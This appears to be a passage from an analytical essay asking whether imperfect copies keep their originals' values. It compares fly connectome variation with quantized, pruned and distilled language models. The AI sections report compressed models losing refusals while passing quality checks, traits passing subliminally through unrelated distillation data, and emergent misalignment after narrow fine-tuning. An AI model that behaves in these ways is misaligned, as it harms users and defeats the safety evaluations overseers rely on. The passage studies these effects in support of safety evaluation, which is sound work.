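
| Comparison | Average in the second hemisphere | Weakest quarter | Weakest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain to FlyWire | 29 synapses | Fewer than 13 | 1 or 2 |
| FlyWire, left to right | 31 synapses | 21 or fewer | 8 or fewer |

Some of this variation comes from the mapping. For the compass circuit, Yad and Nabila found that switching software could make almost as much difference as switching flies. When Schlegel and colleagues simulated the known errors in FlyWire, 65 percent of the variation between its two sides fell within the range that errors alone would produce. They advise against interpreting differences in connection strength of 30 percent or less. Other differences are too large to dismiss. One type of neuron that carries commands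 to the nerve cord receives 34 synapses from a particular partner on the right side of the FlyWire brain, but none on the left and none in the hemibrain.

Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the connections most important to brain function should recur across flies. Selecting for recurring connections is a sensible way to find what flies have in common, and a modeller missing data on one of these connections could reasonably borrow it from another fly. But it is the wrong way to reproduce an individual fly, because the differences between flies' wiring must lie in the connections that don't recur or that vary in strength. Many of these are weak, and maps record weak connections least reliably.

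### Differences that show in behaviour

Some of these differences affect what a fly does. Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, watched flies walk back and forth between two black stripes that they could see but not reach. Some flies walked a narrow path and others meandered. Each fly kept its own style, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.77 between tests on different days. The trait did not pass to offspring. When the team separately bred the flies with the narrowest paths and those with the widest, both sets of offspring varied as much as the original population.

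The difference lay largely in the dorsal cluster neurons, visual cells that send axons to the opposite side of the brain. Chance events during development determine how many of these axons reach a region called the medulla, so the number often differs between left and right. Among 103 flies, those with more asymmetric wiring tended to walk a narrower path. The correlation was −0.67, so the asymmetry accounted for about 45 percent of the variance. The team found it by comparing 36 measures of behaviour with 37 of anatomy. Comparing so many pairs tends to exaggerate the strongest correlation, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce one this strong in this many flies. The correlation disappeared when the team silenced the neurons, and flies given an artificial asymmetry headed for the stripes more directly.

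All these flies were attracted to the stripes and differed only in how they approached them. A preference between two smells is closer to a value. In *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025) put genetically matched flies in tunnels with a different unpleasant odour at each end and recorded which end each fly preferred. They then imaged activity in the antennal lobe.

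| Measurement | Flies | Variance in preference explained |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of receptor neurons | 35 | 3% (no better than chance) |
| Activity of projection neurons, first group | 47 | 15% |
| Activity of projection neurons, second group | 22 | 31% |
| Activity of projection neurons, both groups | 69 | 20% |
| Density of a synaptic protein | 53 | 9% |

The result for projection neurons is fairly convincing because it held in a second group of flies tested weeks later. Smelling the odours during the test might have changed the neurons' activity, so the team exposed 27 other flies to the same odours in the same pattern as earlier flies. These flies' neural activity did not reflect that experience. The true relationship may be stronger than 20 percent, since both preference and activity are hard to measure and drift over time. Churgin and colleagues estimate that the figure would be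 46 percent without these problems, but their 90 percent interval runs from 6 to 90 percent.

A wiring map doesn't record activity, so the last row of the table is more relevant to copying. The protein in that row, Bruchpilot, sits where a neuron releases its transmitter, and its density in the receptor neurons' terminals roughly indicates how closely packed those release sites are. The evidence is weak because the team had used 22 of the 53 flies to build the prediction, and in the other 31 the protein explained 8 percent of the variance, which could be chance.

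A simulation by Churgin's group gives some further support. It modelled the antennal lobe with 3,062 neurons and the hemibrain's wiring, varying one feature at a time to imitate chance differences in development. Varying the density of synapses onto the projection neurons, or the particular set of receptor neurons, produced differences in activity like those between real flies. Varying the local neurons produced much less of this variation. Part of a fly's preference may therefore depend on small differences at a single relay, where an error of a few synapses per cell would look unimportant to anyone checking the whole map.

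An individual fly's character also depends on where the fly is tested. Mathejczyk, Knief and colleagues (2026), in *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested 400 flies in round arenas and Y-shaped mazes, at two temperatures and in light and darkness. Flies that walked fast at one temperature also walked fast at the other, with a correlation above 0.8, and the same was true of light and darkness. But a fly's speed in the round arena barely predicted its speed in the maze, with a correlation of 0.09. Changing the type of arena had little effect on the group's average behaviour but greatly changed how individuals ranked within the group. A copy that matched its original in one arena could therefore be wrong in another, and comparing group averages would not reveal the error.

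### What averaging does to a preference

When modellers have no measurement for a cell, they often use the average for its type. Suppose flies divide their time between odours A and B, and the share they spend with A follows a normal distribution with a mean of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 15 points. About a quarter of the flies then prefer B, including one that spends only 30 percent of its time with A.

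If average values for the cells produce an average preference, a copy of this fly that relies on them will spend 60 percent of its time with A. Because that matches the species average, comparing the copy with other flies would reveal no error. But the copy's preference is 30 points away from the original's and favours the opposite odour. If the original's preference usually shifts by 5 points from one day to the next, the copy's error is six times that shift.

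The next table shows four methods applied to this whole invented population. With each method, the copies spend 60 percent of their time with A on average, as the originals do.

| Source of the missing values | Standard deviation among copies | Average error | Copies that prefer the wrong odour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population average | 0 points | 12 points | 25% |
| Another fly, chosen at random | 15 points | 17 points | 38% |
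| Prediction explaining 20% of the variance | 7 points | 11 points | 24% |
| Prediction explaining 46% of the variance | 10 points | 9 points | 20% |

Borrowing from a random fly gives the most realistic population, with the right mean and spread, but also the largest errors. A laboratory that compared a hundred such copies with a hundred flies would find no difference between the groups, so it would have to compare each copy with its own original to find the errors. The third row uses the share of variance that projection-neuron activity explained in Churgin's experiment. Explaining that much variance is a real scientific result, but it barely reduces the number of copies with the wrong preference. Even at the more hopeful figure of 46 percent, one copy in five would prefer the wrong odour.

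An average is sometimes not typical of the individuals it came from. In the stomach circuits of crustaceans, different settings can produce the same rhythm, and *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior* reports that measurements of the same identified neurons vary two- to six-fold. Suppose a cell fires normally when two of its properties multiply to 12. One cell has values of 2 and 6, and another has 6 and 2. Both work, but a cell with their average values, 4 and 4, would not fire normally, because those multiply to 16. Saska and Nowotny (2016), in *Methods for building accurate models of individual neurons*, describe it as a known problem that a model averaging several cells of one type can fail to behave like any of them.

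Averaging across flies could undo a compensation in the mushroom body. Schlegel and colleagues counted about 2,590 Kenyon cells on each side of the FlyWire brain but 1,917 in the hemibrain. Most of the extra cells belong to one type, and each cell of that type receives input from an average of about 5.8 smell channels in FlyWire, compared with 8.8 in the hemibrain. Inhibition per cell is also lower in FlyWire, so the balance between excitation and inhibition stays about the same. A modeller who kept FlyWire's cell count but gave each cell of that type the hemibrain's number of channels would increase its inputs by about half and upset the balance.

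Averaging also combines distinct wiring patterns. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* reports that in about 95 percent of wild-type flies, one group of neurons connects to a small structure on the right side of the brain only, while in the other 5 percent it connects on both sides. Averaging over all flies would give every copy a weak connection on the left, which fits neither group. MRC LMB reports wiring differences between the sexes in 12 percent of the neurons in the male brain and 4 percent of those in the female brain, so an average over both sexes would also be a poor guide to either.

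### What an individual has learned

Averaging by cell type can erase a memory completely. When a fly learns to avoid an odour, synapses from the few Kenyon cells that respond to that odour weaken. The inputs to these cells are largely random, so the same training weakens a different set of synapses in each fly.

Suppose 100 Kenyon cells of one type each connect with a strength of 1 to an output neuron that drives approach. An odour activates five of them, so the output neuron receives 5 units. Punishment then cuts those five connections to 0.2. The punished odour now delivers 1 unit, while an odour that activates five other cells still delivers 5. If a modeller replaces every connection with the average for the type, 0.96, both odours deliver 4.8 units. The copy has the same total synaptic strength as the original, but it approaches the odour that the original had learned to avoid.

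To keep the memory, a modeller needs the strength of each individual connection, and can get it from images only if learning leaves a visible trace. Long-term memories probably have a physical basis that outlasts the brain's activity, because they survive deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, a surgical procedure that temporarily stops circulation and brain activity. But many kinds of change could store them. Electron microscopy can show whether synapses have formed, disappeared or changed size, but it can show few of the molecular changes.

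Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists where they thought long-term memories were stored. Of those who answered, 70.5 percent agreed that memories are stored mainly in lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength rather than in molecular or subcellular details. They agreed less on whether memories could be read out. 45.6 percent thought it possible in principle to extract at least one specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a complete static snapshot of a brain, including its biomolecules, and 32.1 percent did not. When asked what else might be needed, 46.5 percent chose recordings of changing activity.

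Opinion was also split on real preservation methods. Respondents estimated the chance that a brain fixed with chemicals and then stored at very low temperature would retain enough information to decode some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41 percent, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent. Specialists in memory storage gave a median of 30 percent and the broader group 50 percent, a gap that may be due to chance because only 33 specialists responded. Response rates were low, at 12.1 percent for the specialists and 7.3 percent for the others, so the survey may not represent the field well.

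The main dissent concerns the role of synapses in storing memory. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, accept that most studies support such a role but consider the evidence inconclusive. When tissue from the hippocampus is cooled, the small spines that carry many synapses disappear, then grow back in the same places on rewarming. Something other than the spines may therefore store their locations. Even a perfect wiring map would miss any part of a memory stored inside cells.

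A direct demonstration would help settle the matter. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) describes a $100,000 prize for the first person to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses alone. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, hopes to see a winner within a few years, but no one had claimed the prize as of December 2025.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked about an emulation built from a detailed structural map of one animal's brain and recordings of activity only from other members of its species. The median respondent saw a 40 percent chance that such an emulation could in theory reproduce the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. With recordings from the animal itself, the median rose to 62 percent. Part of that increase may come from the wording, because the second question also assumed that the map captured every structure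 important for memory. Still, many of these neuroscientists apparently expect a copy to need measurements of the original animal that neither a scan of a dead brain nor an average over other brains would provide.

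## Values in compressed and distilled AI models

An AI language model computes its answers from its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. A developer can copy the weights exactly, but an exact copy costs as much to run as the original, so many of the copies people use are approximate. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that almost every widely used language model runs in a compressed form, while safety testing usually covers only the uncompressed one. Researchers have begun to compare the two, and their results are the closest AI equivalent to the fly experiments.

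### Copying the mechanism or copying the outputs

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which changes the weight slightly. Pruning sets some of the weights, often half, to zero. Both keep the original's layers and most of its connections, so the result resembles an emulation with errors. Quantization is like recording the strength of every synapse imprecisely, and pruning is like leaving some synapses out of a wiring map.

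Distillation builds a new mechanism by training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. The student may have a different number of layers and entirely different weights. This resembles restoring behaviour by fitting, as when a trained decoder made a worm's connectome produce fly-like walking. Training brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's on the training prompts, but the two may differ on other prompts.

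In practice the methods overlap. GPTQ and AWQ, two popular kinds of 4-bit quantization, use sample text to decide how to round the weights, which is a mild form of fitting. The distilled students that von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) tested in *UniComp* began as cut-down versions of their teachers, so they also inherited part of their teachers' mechanism.

### Rounding to four bits

Four bits can store 16 different values. In the simplest scheme, a group of weights, typically 128 of them, shares one scale $s$, and each weight $w$ becomes a whole number from −7 to 7 multiplied by that scale:

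$$s = \frac{\max |w|}{7}, \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

The table applies this to five invented weights, which have a scale of 0.1 on their own. Adding a sixth weight of 2.8 to the group raises the scale to 0.4.

| Original weight | Rounded, scale 0.1 | Rounded, scale 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| −0.33 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
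| −0.26 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| **Sum: 0.27** | **0.2** | **0** |

If each of these five weights receives an input of 1, together they contribute 0.27 in the original and 0.2 in the copy. When the group also includes the large weight, the five contribute nothing in the copy, even if the large weight receives no input. One outlier therefore makes the other weights in its group less accurate. With 8 bits, the same scheme has 127 steps on each side of zero instead of 7, so the largest possible error is about 18 times smaller.

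This kind of rounding can round a weight to zero but cannot reverse its sign, so it cannot cause an error like the one in BANC that turned an inhibitory neuron into an excitatory one.

### Close preferences reverse first

A rounding error can reverse a preference if it is large compared with the strength of that preference. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, measured this in reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models or pick the best of several candidates. A reward model is close to an explicit set of preferences. It prefers one answer to another by a margin $m$, the difference between their scores. If quantization adds random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to that margin, the preference reverses with probability

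$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A preference with a margin of half of $\sigma$ reverses 31 percent of the time. At twice $\sigma$ the figure is 2.3 percent, and at four times $\sigma$ it is about 3 in 100,000.

The team compared 16-bit reward models with 4-bit versions on 2,985 pairs of answers. The table shows the results for NF4, a common 4-bit format.

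| Base of the reward model | Accuracy at 16 bits | Accuracy at 4 bits | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 87.5% | 85.5% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 88.4% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 92.1% | 91.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 95.1% | 94.9% | 1.2% |

In the Llama model, 60 preferences changed from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed despite the 119 reversals. In every combination of reward model and 4-bit method, at least 89 percent of the reversals had margins smaller than twice $\sigma$. The smallest Qwen3 model made 25 percent of its decisions with margins that small and the largest only 7 percent, which explains why the largest was more stable.

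In all 30 combinations, the formula predicted somewhat more reversals than occurred, so its estimates for reward models are conservative. It was less reliable for chat models acting as judges. For one of them, it predicted that 23.6 percent of decisions would change, but 37.6 percent did.

Many reversals between nearly equal answers do no harm. When reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, quantization changed which solution they picked for 15 to 66 percent of the problems, but changed the final answer for only 3 to 10 percent. The harm was clearer when the alternatives included wrong solutions written to be persuasive. In the models below 8 billion parameters, simple rounding turned 146 choices from right to wrong and 54 from wrong to right. In a second family of models, NF4 quantization corrected more choices than it made wrong.

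Answers about social groups follow a similar pattern. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantized versions of them. On some tests, up to 21 percent of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the average bias stayed the same. Bias worsened by up to 18.6 percent for some groups and improved by up to 14.1 percent for others. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as confident ones, and 4-bit versions changed 4 to 6 times as much as 8-bit ones. Training models to be less certain before quantizing them made more answers switch, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause of the switching. Unlike in the reward models, larger size did not consistently protect against these changes.

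### Refusals

Refusing to help with a harmful request is better evidence of a model's values than choosing between two similar answers, because it shows which outcomes the model avoids. The evidence is imperfect, since a model that complies may have failed to recognise the harm.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine versions, the refusal rate fell by more than 10 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. The largest fall was 68 points, in a version of Llama 3.2 1B compressed with GPTQ. Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell by 12 points with GPTQ and 16 with AWQ.

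In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found a much smaller effect. They tested eight models below 2 billion parameters and used human labels to correct the automatic ones. NF4 raised compliance with harmful requests by 2.6 points on average. Llama 3.2 1B was among their models too, and its refusals fell by only 0.4 points.

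Different prompts and judges could explain some of the gap between 0.4 and 68 points, but the rounding method probably explains much of it. In Kadadekar's own tests, which used the same judge throughout, the 4-bit format Q4_K_M never changed refusals by more than 2.7 points. The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of error for this purpose, because two 4-bit copies can differ from each other far more than one of them differs from the original.

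The way an effect is measured can create or hide it. The keyword detector that Abbas's team first used caught only a third of the refusals that human annotators found, in a sample that deliberately included known problem cases. It missed refusals from one family of models because they contained a curly apostrophe it did not recognise. In a test where models chose between correct and false answers, NF4 quantisation raised one model's accuracy by 9.8 points under one scoring rule and lowered it by 13.6 under another.

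Even an unchanged model can respond differently to the same question. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model's decision to refuse flipped between repeated runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 5.1 percent at a temperature of 0 and 23.6 percent at 1, where temperature sets how randomly the model chooses words. In one 8-bit format, Abbas and colleagues found that rearranging which questions the computer processed together changed 57 to 119 percent as many answers as quantization had. An experimenter who runs each version once will count some of this variation as copying error, so it is as necessary to measure the original's own variation here as it is for flies.

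Examining a copy's internal activity does not settle the matter either, because the copy can evidently keep the distinction between harmful and harmless requests while acting on it much less often. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activity that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that pruning shifts this direction but quantization keeps it, and concludes that quantized models preserve the original's safety. Kadadekar also found the direction nearly unchanged in every quantized model he probed (cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical), including models whose refusals had collapsed.

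### Honesty and moral judgement

Honesty is harder to test than refusal, because a false answer may come from ignorance. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models whether simple statements were true. At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 8B judged 97.2 percent of plain affirmative statements correctly. Two 4-bit versions scored 95.1 and 96.8 percent, and two 2-bit versions scored 85.1 and 68.5 percent. The 70-billion-parameter model lost less than one percentage point even at 2 bits.

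These scores mostly measure whether the model can recognise the truth. When prompted to lie, quantized models often gave false answers, although their internal activity still separated true statements from false ones. The false answers would be evidence that quantization reduced honesty only if the original models refused the same instruction.

Von Rad and colleagues tested moral judgement with scenarios in which one action is clearly better than the other. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B's results on these scenarios with its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

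| Version | Clear moral choices | Exam | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0% | 61.4% | 76.8% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 98.5% | 61.2% | 73.3% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 97.8% | 61.4% | 71.6% |
| Half the weights pruned | 89.4% | 40.6% | 19.5% |
| Two in every four weights pruned | 79.6% | 27.6% | 4.4% |
| Distilled, fewer layers | 90.4% | 60.9% | 30.0% |
| Distilled, narrower layers | 81.2% | 58.0% | 51.6% |

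Quantization barely affected the moral choices. Pruning damaged them, but much less than it damaged the model's abilities. With two of every four weights removed, the model scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing on the exam, yet still chose the better action in four cases out of five. The moral choices may have held up better only because the scenarios were easy. It takes more error to change a choice made by a wide margin, and the exam questions were hard even for the original model.

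The distilled model with narrower layers lost 18 points on moral choices but only 3 on the exam. Some of the loss on moral choices may reflect answers that did not fit the question rather than a change in values, because the model also followed instructions less than half as well as the original. With a different distillation method, applied to Qwen2.5 7B, the distilled model scored 99.1 percent on clear moral choices, compared with 99.9 percent for its teacher.

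Other tests give conflicting results on how stable such scores are. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), whose measures include ethics, found that trustworthiness largely survives quantization, with a moderate drop of 4 percent in one very small model. Lu (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision*, found that scores for machine ethics and fairness were unstable across compression methods and levels.

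### Whether values shift before ability

Whether values or abilities fail first depends partly on how they are measured. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) gave three models 12,148 questions about people from different social groups. The questions never included enough information to answer them, so the right response was always "unknown". The researchers asked each question five times and selected those to which the 16-bit model never gave a stereotyped answer. The table shows the share of these questions that received at least one stereotyped answer after quantization. Brackets show the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

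| Bits | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% (+0.05%) | 0.9% (+0.05%) | 0.5% (−0.2%) |
| 6 | 0.3% (+0.4%) | 0.9% (+0.4%) | 1.3% (+1.5%) |
| 4 | 2.2% (+4.0%) | 5.6% (+2.8%) | 3.4% (+10.5%) |
| 3 | 6.0% (+27.5%) | 17.7% (+10.2%) | 21.1% (+83.3%) |

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that perplexity misses the new stereotypes. This is plausible for Mistral, but in Phi-3.5-mini perplexity had already risen by a tenth at 4 bits. The percentages for perplexity and new stereotypes also measure different things, so comparing them cannot show which changed first. Some new stereotypes will also appear by chance. A model that gives a stereotyped answer 5 percent of the time has a 77 percent chance of giving none in five tries and a 23 percent chance of giving at least one in the next five. Running the 16-bit model twice would show how often this happens.

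Counting changed answers allows a direct comparison between changes in values and changes in abilities. Among the eight models that Abbas and colleagues tested, NF4 changed an average of 8.8 percent of the outcomes on harmful requests and 9.1 percent of the choices between a correct answer and a false one. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a similar earlier result, in which 5 to 13.6 percent of answers switched between right and wrong while overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percent.

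On this measure, refusals and factual choices shift together. Ability looks more stable in most comparisons because gains and losses cancel in the average. However, the share of outcomes that changed varied much more between models for refusals, from 0.8 to 28.1 percent, than for factual choices, from 5.3 to 14.0 percent.

Von Rad and colleagues compared scores across 17 combinations of model and compression method. Ethics scores rose and fell with ability, but safety scores were almost uncorrelated with it (rank correlation −0.04). The safety result deserves less weight because the published scores for resisting manipulative prompts repeat the same values across different compression methods.

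The kind of change can also depend on a model's size. In *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026), quantization made an 8-billion-parameter model less varied in what it said. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters kept their content but used 19 and 12 percent more dashes, respectively. None gave more stereotyped answers. Most of the evidence on compression comes from models of these sizes or smaller, so it may overstate how much the largest models change.

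### A few weights that matter more than the rest

Some models depend heavily on a few individual weights, known as super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that setting these weights to zero caused a catastrophic loss of ability in all five models whose super weight locations had been published in earlier work. Searching for the largest weights did not reliably find them, and some models seem to have none. Super weights resemble the three neurons that carry the walking rhythm in the simulated fly.

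These results concern general ability, and the evidence for values is weaker. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) proposes protecting the weights that matter most for fairness and safety during quantization, which assumes that those weights can be identified. Kadadekar found that the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. But this was true of quantized models in general, so it does not explain why some stopped refusing and others didn't.

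### What distillation trains

For each prompt $x$, a language model gives every possible next word or word fragment $y$ a probability. In the standard form of distillation, training adjusts the student's probabilities $p_S$ to match the teacher's, $p_T$, by reducing

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y p_T(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and the average runs over the training prompts. Some methods also match the teacher's internal activity, and others just train the student on text the teacher wrote.

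Suppose the teacher refuses a certain request with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.8. The loss on that prompt is 0.037. If the student instead refuses with probability 0.1, reversing the teacher's preference, the loss is 1.76, nearly 50 times as large. But if only one training prompt in 10,000 is of this kind, the reversal adds less than 0.0002 to the average loss, so training does little to correct it. A prompt that never appears in training adds nothing. Distillation therefore preserves a disposition most reliably in the circumstances that the training data cover.

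### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that its training data do not seem to contain, which Alex Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment, in which a teacher model is given an instruction, such as to be obsessed with cats, and then writes something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud's group found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5 7B. They did not observe it when teacher and student came from different base models.

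Simple algebra shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher acquires a trait through a small change $\Delta$. On an unrelated prompt its output then shifts by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. One small training step towards the teacher's new output changes the student's weights by

$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

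where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes can't be negative. Whatever the prompt is about, the step never takes the student's weights in the opposite direction to the teacher's change.

In a toy example, a model has two weights. The first sets the strength of its preference for cats, and the model's output is the first weight plus twice the second. Raising the teacher's first weight by 1 raises its output by 1. Training a student identical to the original teacher to produce the higher output raises both of the student's weights, so its preference for cats grows slightly. A student from a different base might instead output twice the second weight minus the first. Training it to produce the same higher output would lower its first weight and weaken its preference for cats.

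The algebra guarantees only the direction of a small step, so the trait may not become noticeable. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, which retrains a model by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. If this is right, distillation that updates every weight may pass on fewer hidden traits. Either way, a developer could not tell from reading the training data which of the teacher's preferences the student is likely to acquire.

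### Abilities that distillation leaves behind

A student model that starts from random weights can lack traits that its teacher has but does not show. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes models trained to suppress a skill, either Korean or multiplication and division. These models appeared to have lost the skill but relearned it quickly, which suggests that much of it was still in the weights. The researchers then distilled each model into a randomly initialised student, which behaved like its teacher but relearned the skill substantially more slowly.

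Teacher and student therefore matched in current behaviour but responded differently to new training, much like the fly simulations that kept a preference for an odour but revised it differently. A student could also match its teacher in ordinary behaviour but lack a value that the teacher shows only in rare circumstances. Quantization would probably preserve the mechanism behind such a value, with some rounding error. A student with random starting weights would have to learn the value from the teacher's outputs, and could not if they never revealed it.

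### Narrow retraining and broad dispositions

Retraining a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves in many others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Models trained on similar code did not show this effect when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

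Other groups have reproduced the effect with different training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and the model's score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Adjusting the model's internal activity along a direction for honesty found in the original model raised the honesty score to between 75 and 79 percent, above the original's, but 21 to 24 percent of answers were still misaligned. The retrained model had evidently kept the internal direction for honesty but used it less, as the quantized models had done with refusal.

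Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, but notes that the measured rate depends heavily on the judge and may partly reflect a general loss of capability. Schreiber and Goldstein, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), tried to replicate the effect and found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly the largest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to minor features of the training data. The length of the training answers largely explained why a few good examples had at first seemed to reverse the effect immediately.

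One explanation is that the model already contains a pattern of activity for a badly behaved character, and narrow training strengthens it. Supporting this, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that separately retrained models develop similar internal directions linked to misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity before retraining could predict which prompts would draw misaligned answers afterwards. But *An Emergent Mirage* found little evidence of a stable internal signature.

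Very little retraining can be enough to change a model's values. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which a single rank-1 adapter was enough. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has almost 17 million weights, such an adapter needs only 8,192 numbers. Quantization changes nearly all of a model's weights but usually affects its values far less.

The likely reason is that training pushes the weights in a coordinated way, while rounding errors are closer to random and largely cancel. In a model with a million weights, a change aimed in one direction typically moves the weights a thousand times as far in that direction as a random change of the same total size. The total distance between the original's weights and a copy's is therefore a poor guide to whether their values differ. For the same reason, retraining a compressed model on narrow data to repair it could change its values more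 than the compression did.

### Where the comparison with brains fails

Anyone with a model's files can read its weights exactly, so the developer can choose how much error a copy has, but someone emulating a brain cannot. A brain copy can also have merged neurons, wrongly assigned connections and imputed thresholds, which quantization does not produce. A model that keeps its preferences at 4 bits is therefore weak evidence that a brain copy with a similar amount of error overall would keep its own.

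The original model also stays available after compression. If a compressed model refuses a request, an experimenter can give the original the same request, compare the two models' internal activity layer by layer, and restore the original weights one group at a time until the difference disappears. A fly does not survive the mapping, so nobody can later test it in a situation that the earlier tests left out.

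Unlike tests on a fly, tests on a language model can start from the same state every time, because an ordinary model's weights don't change while it answers. Repeating a test takes only computing time, so researchers could measure even rare failures directly.

Most of the compression studies have not fully used this advantage. Rounding each weight to the nearest level produces the same copy every time, so testing one 4-bit version on thousands of questions shows how that copy behaves, but not how often copies with the same amount of error would fail. An experimenter could instead round each weight up or down at random, favoring the nearer level, to make as many different copies as needed. Testing the roughly 3,000 copies needed to rule out all but very rare failures would be feasible for a small model.

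## Whether surviving behaviour shows surviving values

Minnick's simulated fly usually still finds an odour after losing some of its neurons, and many 4-bit language models still refuse harmful requests. It is tempting to conclude that these copies also want what their originals want. Set out in full, that reasoning is:

1. The copy behaves as the original does in every test.
2. Copying errors that spare the tested behaviour also spare the original's untested dispositions.
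3. The original's values are dispositions of this kind.
4. Small differences stay small as the copy learns and acts.

Therefore the copy keeps the original's values. The last premise matters because a copy could start out with nearly the right values and lose them later.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a copy chooses differently from the original in a proportion $p$ of situations. It will then pass $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty is

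$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

An experimenter who has seen no failures can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than this.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so it is about 0.3 percent after 1,000 trials. Even that may be too high for a copy that acts often, since a copy making 1,000 choices a day could get three wrong daily.

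If the trials are not independent, the true bound is higher. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 trials with ten odours, and the copy always responds to a given odour in the same way. The laboratory has in effect run ten trials, so the copy could be wrong about as many as 26 percent of odours.

The bound also covers only situations like those in the sample. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 times, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90 percent of the time. That may not matter while the situation stays rare, but the copy might later live somewhere it is common. An emulated person would immediately meet many situations outside the sample, because no human has ever been copied, paused or run at several times normal speed.

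Experimenters can partly overcome this by searching for failures instead of sampling at random. The trials then no longer represent ordinary life, so the bound no longer applies, but passing trials where failure seemed most likely is more reassuring than passing a thousand easy ones. Graded measurements also help because they can reveal a weakened preference before it changes a choice, as valence did in Minnick's trained flies.

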